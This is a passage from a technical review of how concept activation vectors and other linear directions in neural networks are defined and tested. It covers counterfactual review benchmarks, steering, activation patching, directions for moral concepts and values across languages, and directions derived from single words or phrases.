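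Text CAVs also depend heavily on where the examples come from. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer used CAVs to identify gender in short biographies. The F1 was 0.91 with examples from other biographies and 0.45 with examples from a different data set. For race, it was just 0.08 when they trained on texts that mention race and tested on tweets in different dialects, although the label "race" covers two quite different concepts here.

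### Changing one aspect of a review

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a data set for checking explanations against measured effects. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to edit them. Each edit made one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, bad or unmentioned, and the editors tried to keep everything else the same. The data set has 15,089 texts in total. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's instructions.

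In a simplified example from the paper, a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars. When the review is edited to say the lobster was terrible, it gets two. On average, changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars, while the same change to noise raised them by 0.72. For BERT, an early transformer trained to predict the star ratings, the predicted ratings rose by 1.90 and 0.75 stars.

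For a review x and its edited version x′, the measured effect is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where f gives the model's probabilities for the five ratings. Each explanation method has to predict this list of five changes. Abraham and colleagues measure the error in three ways. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, checks only whether the prediction points the right way. A second measure compares only the sizes of the predicted and actual effects. Ordinary straight-line distance reflects both.

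The original TCAV score is a share of a whole class, so it can't predict what happens to one review. Abraham and colleagues used the raw sensitivity for each rating k instead, and put it through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

estimateₖ = tanh(∇fₖ(a) · v)

Here a is the review's activation, and v comes from a linear classifier trained to separate reviews that mention the aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't.

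They compared TCAV with three methods that don't use the model's internals and three that do. Of the first three, one finds another real review whose aspects match those of the edited version and uses the model's output on it. Another predicts the output from the aspect labels by regression, and the third takes the average difference in output between reviews with different labels. Among the methods that use internals, INLP repeatedly fits linear classifiers for an aspect and removes their directions from the activations, CausaLM trains a new version of the model to remove the aspect from its representations, and ConceptSHAP divides credit for the prediction among several CAVs. The table gives the errors for BERT.

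| Method | Cosine distance | Error in size | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

TCAV was no better than a random guess at predicting which way the ratings would move. Its cosine distance stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three rating scales. It did beat random guessing on straight-line distance, but probably only because its predictions were very small. A method that always predicted no effect would have the same error on both of the last two measures, and TCAV's errors on them were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.82.

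### Why the direction failed

Abraham and colleagues say more analysis is needed to explain why TCAV struggled, but their set-up suggests two reasons. The direction represents whether a review mentions the food, while the rating depends on whether the food is good. TCAV also gets no information about which edit will be made.

Suppose that making the food bad changes the probabilities of a low, middling and high rating by (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), and making it good again changes them by (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6). If the method predicts (0.1, 0, −0.1) both times, the cosine distances are about 0.01 and 1.99, which average to 1.00. The real predictions can differ a little because the gradients at the two reviews won't be identical, but nothing in the method makes the predictions point in opposite directions.

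The result therefore shows only that sensitivity to a "mentions the food" direction doesn't predict what happens when someone edits what a review says about the food. The model may still have a usable direction for good as opposed to bad food, but finding it would require a contrast set of complaints about food. TCAV also extrapolates from the effect of a tiny push to that of a complete change, and the output may not change at a steady rate in between.

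INLP gives some reason to think linear directions can do better. It also starts from linear classifiers for whether an aspect is present, yet it had the lowest cosine distance for BERT. This is possibly because removing a direction changes each activation by a different amount, depending on how far the activation already lies along that direction, so praise and complaints can get different predictions. But INLP can estimate only the effect of removing an aspect from a review, and with GPT-2 its cosine distance was 1.00 too.

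Someone who only wants to know how food affects the predicted rating can look up a similar review instead of using TCAV. This method was at least as good as TCAV on all three measures for BERT and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

### The test repeated on newer models

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, repeated the test with longer texts and more concepts. The tasks were predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing illnesses from forum posts and grading job applicants from personal statements. For each task, they specified which concepts influence which others. In the job applicant task, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the grade. GPT-4o wrote each text from a list of concept values, a persona and a template. To change a concept, they changed its value, updated the values that depend on it,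 and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

They then checked how often each method puts two concepts in the right order of importance, where guessing would give 0.5. They tested CAVs only in combination with ConceptSHAP, on three fairly small models: DeBERTa, T5 and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages were 0.44 for violence, 0.33 for illness and 0.46 for job applicants. By my count, 88 of the 210 underlying comparisons were correct.

 

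On the same models, the best method scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85. It looks up real texts that are similar according to a model trained on the same task. For illness, Toker and colleagues also tried erasing every linear trace of a symptom from the activations, which scored 0.62.

Concept directions still do badly on this kind of test, but it's hard to tell whether the directions themselves are the cause. The cause may be ConceptSHAP, which also did worse than TCAV on two of the three measures for BERT. The benchmark includes GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but Toker and colleagues didn't compute concept directions for either, so their results don't show how well CAVs would do on large current models.

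The right answer also differs between the two benchmarks. In earlier work on the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to write the edited version gave the best explanations. In LIBERTy, this did worse than looking up similar texts. Toker and colleagues think language models did well on the reviews because they edit text as people do, changing as little as possible. In LIBERTy, the effect of gender includes the changes in education that follow from it. A direction that represented only gender would miss those changes, though someone checking a hiring model for discrimination might want to leave them out.

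### Using a CAV to control what a model writes

Steering is another way to test a CAV. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering method called GCAV, which is unrelated to the method of the same name that merges CAVs across layers. It uses about 100 pairs of prompts that lead a model to write with and without a concept such as toxicity. The CAV is the normalized weight vector of a logistic regression trained on the model's activations, v = w/‖w‖.

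Most steering methods use one strength for every input. Zhang and colleagues calculate the smallest push that brings the classifier's probability to a chosen target p:

α = (σ⁻¹(p) − b − w·h) / ‖w‖

For example, if w·h + b is 2, the classifier gives a probability of 0.88 that the output will be toxic. With ‖w‖ = 4 and a target probability of 0.5, α is −0.5. If a prompt is already below the target, its activation is left unchanged. This method guarantees only that the classifier's prediction changes, so the output needs to be checked separately.

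On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the test, the better version of GCAV cut the average toxicity of a Llama 2 chat model's output from 0.18 to 0.09, as scored by an outside tool. A method with a fixed strength reached 0.16. The reduction was smaller for the base model, from 0.41 to 0.35. When the task was to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, the chat model succeeded 56% of the time with GCAV and 53% with a simple instruction. The base model succeeded 48% of the time with either, so the claim that GCAV consistently does better holds only for the chat model. The fixed-strength method also used a different direction, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from adjusting the strength.

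In the sample outputs, when the chat model was steered towards sports and asked how to make a bomb, it refused to help with bombs or other "dangerous sports equipment". When steered with the direction for film, it said the request was not within its "ethical film". "Film" appeared where "guidelines" would normally go, so that direction was at least partly a direction for the word itself.

TCAV's sensitivity is calculated from a class score, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes using the total probability of the tokens that express the concept instead. One can then calculate how this probability changes with a small push along the concept direction, and add up the effect over later tokens.

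### Swapping one direction between two sentences

Activation patching uses pairs of texts to measure how much of a concept a direction carries. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, applied it to gender in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Take the sentence openings "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", with activations h₁ and h₂. For a direction d of length one, the patched activation is

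h = h₂ + (d·h₁ − d·h₂)d

This gives the "his" sentence the "her" sentence's position along d and changes nothing else. If d carries all the information about gender that the model uses, the model should now continue as it would after "her". The score measures how far the output moves from the "his" prediction to the "her" prediction.

Directions from ordinary probes did badly. Fabien got much better results by searching directly for the direction that made patching work best, and this direction also worked on harder sentences and in French. Fabien was less enthusiastic in a later note, reporting that the method did much worse on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, while removing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

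Patching has since become a common test. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses it to check whether part of a model carries a given variable, with a fixed counterfactual input for every example. But a high score doesn't show that a direction carries *only* the concept, since a direction that carried everything the model represented would score perfectly. Fabien therefore also tested the directions on unrelated concepts. The score is only a lower bound, because even a perfect direction for gender will fall short if the two sentences differ in some other way that affects the output.

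### Why clean pairs are hard to write

Pronouns are unusually easy to edit because one can swap "his" for "her" without changing the rest of the sentence. Even restaurant reviews are harder. One pair in the CEBaB data changes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The pair is supposed to show the effect of no longer mentioning a bad ambiance, but the rating rises from one star to five because the edit reverses the whole verdict. In another pair, the editor made a restaurant loud by replacing the word "HOTEL", which also removed the mention of a hotel.

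Abstract concepts are harder to edit out without changing anything else. If a writer removes grief from a story about a funeral by deleting the word "grief" and the tears, readers will still infer grief from the death, so the edit risks defining the concept by a few words. Removing the death also changes the events, the setting and much of the vocabulary. With fairness, it isn't even clear what should stay the same. If a judge stops listening to one side, the verdict might change too, and the person writing the pair has to decide whether that change is part of the concept.

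Researchers also use such pairs to judge other methods. For example, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts without labels and evaluates them against linear probes on counterfactual pairs, so any flaw in the pairs also affects the evaluation.

Researchers can also use imperfect pairs and correct for the other differences afterwards. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a method in which a steered model writes the altered texts, a separate measure records how strongly each one expresses the concept, and a statistical adjustment accounts for the rest of the text. For grief or fairness, however, that measure needs a definition of the concept too.

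## Right and wrong: moral concepts defined by sentences

Morality is a demanding test of whether example sentences can define an abstract concept, because wrongness can't be observed directly, as stripes in a photo or a mention of food in a review can. The word "kill" appears in both "kill people" and "kill time", and helping someone is usually good, but perhaps not if the person is a thief.

### A moral axis from 64 verbs

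In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a single direction from things one shouldn't do to things one should. They put 64 verbs, including "murder", "smile" and "travel", into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?" They used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on pairs of sentences, to turn each question into one vector, called an embedding.

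They averaged the ten embeddings for each verb and took the first principal component of the 64 averages, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation between verbs. They called this vector m the moral direction, and scored any new phrase with embedding u by

score(u) = (u · m) / |u₀ · m|

where u₀ is the embedding for killing people, the most extreme phrase they tested. Killing people therefore scores −1, and good actions should score close to 1.

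To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I steal money?", to 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries. The scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the workers. In the table, 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no.

| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
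| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The computation uses no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have, since many came from lists of good and bad actions in earlier research. When Schramowski and colleagues drew three random sets from the thousand most common English verbs, the correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01, so the main difference among ordinary verbs is not necessarily moral.

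The score for killing time shows that the direction captures more than the verb, because "killing" alone scores −0.9. The direction also picked out the better of two statements in 84% of 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person.

It is much less clear that the direction captures morality. Greeting a friend scores far higher than helping old people, though people approved of both equally. Among the ten examples in the paper's main table that more students approved of than not, the direction's scores correlate with the students' answers at only about −0.15. Ten selected examples are few, but they suggest that the high overall correlation comes mostly from separating approved actions from condemned ones. The positive verbs include "hug", "cuddle" and "celebrate", so the direction may run from violence to friendliness.

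Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to filter the words GPT-2 could choose next. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 29%. This reduction is useful, but a direction for hostile language might produce it too.

### Traitors like you

Some of the strongest criticism comes from a follow-up that Schramowski co-wrote, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022). It repeated the method in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. Without the extra training on sentence pairs, the correlation with people's answers was between −0.30 and 0.12 in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. After that training, it was between 0.74 and 0.86 in every language.

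That training used labels for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, so it probably didn't teach the models right from wrong. It may have made moral differences stand out more. Still, a direction found only after this training is weak evidence about what the original models represent.

Hämmerl and colleagues then scored lines from film subtitles. "Traitors like you!" scored 0.19 with an English model and 0.72 with a multilingual one, while the German version scored below zero with both. The researchers suspect that the words "like you" raised the English scores. "They're dying to meet you" scored −0.31 with the multilingual model. They found these lines among the translations whose scores differed most, so the examples show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

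The method also handled negation poorly, so when Hämmerl and colleagues applied it to a questionnaire about moral values, they removed words such as "not" and "never". They also reworded statements that condemned something bad, because the words for the bad thing made the score negative. The abuse classifiers described earlier had a similar problem with sentences that objected to abuse. Even with the edited questionnaire, the scores didn't match the average pattern of human answers in the countries that Hämmerl and colleagues compared.

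### Six directions in place of one

A single axis also can't distinguish cruelty from disloyalty. According to Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, moral judgment draws on several separate concerns. Care, fairness and liberty are *individualizing* foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are *binding* foundations, which hold groups together. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed a direction for each of the six foundations and tested whether the directions form these two groups.

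Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs of sentences based on hand-written ones. Automatic checks and a language model judge reduced these to 40 pairs per foundation, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair has a sentence that involves the foundation and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear classifier for each foundation at every layer.

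The models tested were OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. In both smaller models, the classifier for every foundation reached 100% accuracy at some layer, and none fell below 81% at any layer. Each test had only 16 sentences, so a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was already 94–100% at the first layer, where activations still reflect mostly individual words, so the classifiers may rely on vocabulary. The later tests with fixed word vectors examine this possibility for emotion and pain.

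The cosine similarities between the six directions at one middle layer of this model were as follows.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| Fairness | 0.264 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
| Liberty | 0.221 | 0.236 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Loyalty | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.317 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.242 |
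| Authority | 0.188 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 1 | 0.298 |
| Sanctity | 0.229 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.298 | 1 |

The predicted grouping did not appear. Similarity averaged 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, and the gap stayed between −0.014 and 0.007 at all 16 layers. Clustering didn't recover the groups in any of the three models either. Reblitz-Richardson's significance test adds little evidence, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10.

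Reblitz-Richardson points instead to care and sanctity, which fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protection. But care is closer to loyalty than to sanctity in all three of the paper's similarity matrices, and closer to fairness than to sanctity in two of them. Care and sanctity may share a cluster only because they are left over after liberty, loyalty and authority are grouped together.

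The similarity between liberty and authority is more interesting because the two often require opposite actions. An employee who defies a controlling boss upholds liberty and violates authority. But sentences about either are likely to mention bosses, rules and punishments. The classifiers separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right acts from wrong ones, much as the restaurant classifiers detected whether a review mentioned the food.

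All the similarities are positive, so the directions share something. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for properties such as tense and topic, and their average similarity was 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when non-moral directions shared one set of neutral sentences. The moral pairs avoid this added similarity because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether the shared part is emotion.

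Other contrast sets can make this shared part disappear. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one version, they subtracted the average activation for the other four foundations from that of the target. With equal numbers of examples, this gives

v = μ − (average of the other four) = (5/4)(μ − μ̄)

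where μ is the average for the target foundation and μ̄ is the average for all five. The five directions must then add up to zero. If they are equally long, their average cosine similarity is exactly −0.25, whatever the model represents.

Yu and colleagues argue that the separation between foundations supports theories with several moral dimensions over theories that reduce morality to harm. With this contrast set, harm would largely cancel out if all five foundations involved it equally, so the separation isn't enough to choose between these theories. They also used breaches of social convention as a contrast set, which avoids the problem. Their main test is more realistic than the OLMo test because it uses Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They report that the directions align with these labels.

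Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from 30 published vignettes that other researchers had written and tested on people. The cosine similarity between the vignette direction and the direction from Claude's sentences for the same foundation was 0.07 for authority and highest for liberty, at 0.21. These values are above chance, and directions computed from five vignettes per foundation are noisy. Still, two reasonable sets of sentences about authority gave nearly perpendicular directions, as the two picture collections did for many visual concepts.

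### The same values in sixteen languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Dong and colleagues used pairs of positive and negative texts from existing data sets for seven values. They translated the English pairs into 15 other languages with Google Translate and recorded the activation at the last token of each text. For each value and language, they then computed the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative texts. A test pair counts as correct if the positive text scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

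They tested three families of models. The table gives results for the largest BLOOMZ model, which has about 7 billion parameters, in English and in Chichewa, a language that makes up 0.00007% of its training text.

| Value | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | English | Chichewa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Exposing an employee who spreads fake news | Covering it up | 91.7% | 69.1% |
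| Deontology (duties) | A bus driver should drive safely | A late bus driver should not pick up passengers | 91.5% | 73.4% |
| Utilitarianism | Getting free milkshakes | Buying a giant cream cheese shake | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| Fairness | A mother doing yardwork | A mother cooking | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Truthfulness | Naming cities rainier than Seattle | Answering that it always rains in Seattle | 84.1% | 74.7% |
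| Toxicity | An ordinary sentence | An obscene insult | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Accuracy in English was 100% for the seventh value, harmfulness. These figures are slightly inflated because Xu and colleagues report the result from the best layer in each case.

They then used the direction from one language to sort pairs in another. They counted a transfer as successful if the transferred direction did at least as well as the language's own, averaged over the seven values. In the models with about 7 billion parameters, transfer succeeded for 30% of the combinations in Llama 2, 38% in Qwen and 51% in BLOOMZ. This standard is strict, since a direction that does one point worse counts as a failure. The English and French directions for the same value were very similar, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with about 0.5 for directions for different values.

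Transfer depended on the balance of languages in the training text. About 90% of Llama 2's training text is English, and its directions transferred mostly from English to other languages. In one comparison, none of the directions from seven other languages sorted English pairs as well as the English direction did. In BLOOMZ, whose training text is more balanced, all seven did.

This is good evidence that a distinction labelled in English can carry over to other languages. But Xu and colleagues translated the texts and kept the English labels, so the results aren't evidence that speakers of those languages would make the same distinction. They leave cultural differences to future work.

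### From separated sentences to a represented concept

These experiments rely on roughly the same argument, and each step of it can fail. The argument is that the sentences express the concept, people agree on the labels, and a direction separates the labelled sentences, so the model represents the concept.

The milkshake and yardwork examples show that sentences can fail to express the concept they are meant to define. The utilitarianism data set records which of two situations is more pleasant, and free milkshakes are pleasant but aren't an example of utilitarian ethics. The fairness data set contrasts sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that go against it, but a mother who cooks isn't treating anyone unfairly. A direction could sort all these pairs correctly and still be useless for recognising an unfair trial. The problem is milder for the questions about verbs. Someone can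 answer yes to "Should I have savings?" because saving is prudent, whether or not it is a moral duty.

People also disagree on some of the labels. The students were evenly split on eating meat, while about 90% of the online workers approved of it. The groups also differed on owning a gun for self-defence. No single score can match both groups on these questions. The moral direction gives eating meat a score of −0.6, which doesn't match either group's view. For the six foundations, one language model wrote the sentences and another judged the pairs, so the labels don't show that people agree.

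Keeping only the sentences that nearly everyone labels the same way would make the labels more reliable, but it would favour easy cases such as murder and smiling, where the vocabulary is enough to identify the label. The disputed cases are often the ones where a moral concept's usual vocabulary is a poor guide to whether the concept applies. Researchers can keep those cases by recording what share of people chose each label, as long as they also state who those people were.

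Separating the training sentences is the easiest step, because Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers had only 64 of them in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where a classifier can separate almost any labelling. Correctly sorting new sentences is better evidence, but these usually come from the same source as the training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the classifiers to stories about moral dilemmas, accuracy fell to 61% in the 1-billion-parameter model and 54% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in over 90% of pairs, but the cut-off between moral and neutral had shifted with the style of the text. This makes the original cut-off unreliable for judging a single text that has no neutral partner.

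Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because another property may separate the sentences equally well. For example, the sentences might describe a nurse who comforts a frightened child, a nephew who tenderly comforts his aunt until she signs over her house, a surgeon who cuts off a crushed leg to save a patient, and a man who cuts off his rival's leg. A direction for right and wrong should give high scores to the nurse and the surgeon, while a direction for kind language would give high scores to the nurse and the nephew. If the tone of the language matches the morality of the act in 90% of test sentences, the direction for kind language will be 90% accurate without representing morality.

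Context can be varied in a similar way. Schramowski and colleagues used a set of everyday moral situations in which one pair contrasts hiding during a game of hide and seek with hiding from a partner after cheating. The act is the same, and only the reason makes the second statement worse. But the word "cheated" also shows which statement is worse. A harder version would use the same words in both texts and change only who did what to whom.

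Dilemmas are harder still, since an act can be right by one standard and wrong by another. In one of 300 that Claude wrote, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction for each pair of conflicting foundations and measured how much of it lay in the plane of the two foundation directions. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson takes the rest as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself, but noise and style could account for much of it. Each direction came from just 16 training pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson also found that differences in style helped to separate the dilemmas from the simpler sentences. Moral concepts may need more examples, since their directions were also slow to stabilize in the later study of 1,036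 pairs of opposites.

It also matters whether the model uses the direction. Removing a foundation's direction from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model changed its continuations about that foundation more than those about other foundations, and adding the direction had the opposite effect. Reblitz-Richardson calls these results preliminary because they lack a comparison with random directions. Yu and colleagues also report that steering shifts moral outputs predictably. Such effects are better evidence of use than accuracy is, but a direction for kind language could also change how a model writes about care.

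## A word or phrase as the whole definition

Anyone who writes example sentences about fairness has to decide which cases count, and the moral data sets show how easy it is to decide wrongly. If a model already represents fairness well, a user could do much less work by supplying only the word and relying on the model's knowledge to define the concept. Researchers first tried this with image networks and later with language models.

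### A phrase in place of pictures

An image classifier can't take a phrase as input. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) get around this with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in the same space, so a photo of a lobster ends up near the words "a photo of a lobster". Once the classifier's features are in that space too, researchers can compare them with any phrase.

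A single linear layer does the conversion. Let f(x) be the classifier's features for image x and g(x) be CLIP's vector for the same image. Moayeri and colleagues choose a matrix W and an offset b to minimise the average of

‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

over the training photos in ImageNet, a large image collection. This is ordinary linear regression and needs no concept labels. The user then puts a phrase such as "red food" into templates like "a photo of …" and averages CLIP's vectors for the results, which gives a vector t. An image's score is the cosine similarity between t and its converted features.

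Ignoring the division by the vectors' lengths, the score is

t·(Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wt)·f(x) + t·b

So Wt is a direction in the classifier's feature space. It serves as a CAV, although nobody collected pictures of the concept. *Text2Concept*, a shorter paper by the same team, calls it a CAV. After one regression, the user can add any number of phrases.

Some networks trained on ImageNet without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. For 28 visual attributes in another data set, the scores had an AUROC of 0.8. A linear classifier using only these 28 scores identified the class of 93.8% of images, compared with 94.5% for one using the true attribute labels. This accuracy doesn't prove that every score measures its named attribute, because the 28 scores could identify the class even if some of them measured something else.

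Most of the networks were barely better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks don't represent what distinguishes one digit from another. Alternatively, the regression may never have learned to convert this information, since digits matter little in most ImageNet photos. A low score for a phrase therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

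The concept a phrase defines also depends on how CLIP encodes the phrase. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so to find images of skis without snow or people, they had to score the three concepts separately and look for images with a high score for skis and low scores for snow and people.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, argue that a single regression is too rough, because it isn't optimised for any particular concept. They train a separate vector v for each phrase, using 1,000 images that CLIP rates as the best and worst matches. If s(x) is CLIP's score for an image, they minimise the average of

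(cos(v, f(x)) − s(x))²

CLIP's scores have a different range from the classifier's, so they first rescale s(x) to the mean and spread typical of the classifier. In one network, the new method needed this step to outperform an ordinary CAV (68.9% accurate) and Text2Concept (70.0%). Its accuracy was 67.2% without rescaling, 74.9% with it, and 77.5% after two further refinements.

The ordinary CAV used ten positive and ten negative pictures, and the new method used the same twenty pictures plus CLIP's scores. The results therefore show that a phrase is a useful supplement when examples are scarce, but not how well a phrase would work alone.

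Huang and colleagues also trained vectors using scores from CLIP instead of labelled pictures. Of the 50 test images that CLIP matched best to a description, 73–86% were among the vector's own top 100, compared with about 5% for a random vector. But CLIP also provided the correct answers for this test, so the result shows only how well the vector imitates CLIP.

They then used such vectors to retrain the last layer of classifiers, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.7 percentage points. The phrases had the form "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ is the class most often confused with k. If CLIP often ignores "not", some of these vectors may partly represent the class they should exclude.

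### One word or forty sentences

A language model can process the name directly. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, computed directions from single words and from sentences to study whether a Llama model can detect changes to its own activations. For nouns such as "dust" and "trumpets", they subtracted the average activation of a list of baseline words:

v = h(word) − (average of h over baseline words)

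For abstract concepts such as betrayal and recursion, they took the difference in means between 20 positive and 20 negative sentences. For betrayal, "He betrayed my trust" is a positive sentence and "He respected my trust" is a negative one.

The first recipe's direction represents whatever distinguishes "trumpets" from an average baseline word, which may include music, brass and the word's spelling, while the second recipe's direction represents what distinguishes betrayal from loyalty. Friends, secrets and trust appear on both sides of the second contrast, so they largely cancel out. A direction for the bare word "betrayal" would probably keep them, because baseline words such as "jackets" and "glaciers" have little to do with trust.

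Averaging over many sentences also reduces noise. Suppose each text adds irrelevant content that is independent of the other texts and has variance σ². A single word leaves a variance of slightly more than σ², while two sets of 20 sentences leave σ²/20 + σ²/20 = σ²/10, so the standard deviation of the noise is about a third as large. The real advantage is probably smaller, since sentences vary more than words do.

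In their main task, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model reached 100% accuracy at some layer and strength with each of the vectors for "origami" and "illusions", which were made from words, and for recursion, which was made from sentences. The study didn't test which method is better, though. The model only has to locate a disturbance, so a vector that represented the wrong concept could do just as well. The later tests with static vectors of emotion labels are more informative about how much the word alone contributes.

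### A phrase in a carrier prompt

Many names consist of several tokens. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't work well, because "hole black" would give the same result. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, instead let the model process the whole phrase and read the direction from the text that follows:

1. They insert the phrase C into a fixed "carrier prompt", which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
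2. They record the activation hₜ(C) at selected tokens t in the sentence about Paris. These tokens come after the phrase, so their activations can reflect it.
3. They subtract μₜ, the background activation at the same position, which they estimate from a separate set of 300 words.
4. They take a weighted average of the results:

v(C) = Σₜ αₜ(hₜ(C) − μₜ)

The weights αₜ are never negative and add up to 1. Since the sentence about Paris is always the same, any difference between two directions must come from the phrases. The 300 words are in effect the contrast set.

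The same words determine the weights. Gong and colleagues choose weights that make each word's direction agree with the one from J-lens, an existing method that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final layer on average, and therefore which tokens it favours. To move a direction from the carrier layer c to another layer s, they find the vector u that minimises

‖Jₛu − J꜀v(C)‖² + λ‖u‖²

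where the matrices Jₛ and J꜀ contain these average effects. The new vector should therefore affect the final layer in about the same way as the old one.

They first tested whether the directions preserve a word's identity. They took 500 new words that are normally single tokens and split each in two, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". The direction computed from the pieces was closest to the J-lens direction for the right word for 98.0–99.8% of the words across five models. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two, worked at most 66.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method combines the pieces correctly, but a direction for producing the word "airport" would pass this test even if it didn't represent airports in other contexts.

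The second test comes closer to testing meaning. It uses 2,400 incomplete statements that describe a concept without naming it. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model needs to get from "black hole" to "event horizon". The right concept ranked in the top ten in 80–99% of cases when Gong and colleagues included it among the candidates, but in 23–62% when the system had to propose the candidates itself. The scoring is somewhat generous in both cases, because a top-ten rank at any of several middle layers counts as a success.

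An older method with a fixed list of concepts scored 68–81% when the list included the right concept. In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the new method scored only slightly higher, at 82–83% compared with 81%.

In the third test, they removed the direction for the concept needed to complete a statement and added the direction for another concept. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model, the new concept's answer entered the ten most likely continuations and the original answer dropped out. Adding the new direction without removing the old one did this in 7–55% of trials, and adding a random direction of matched size did it in under 2%. So a direction computed from a name can change how the model completes a description that never uses that name.

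### What "charge" and "discipline" leave open

Gong and colleagues based their test on descriptions that identify each concept in its ordinary sense. A name like "charge" is less clear because it can mean a property of an electron, a criminal accusation or a price.

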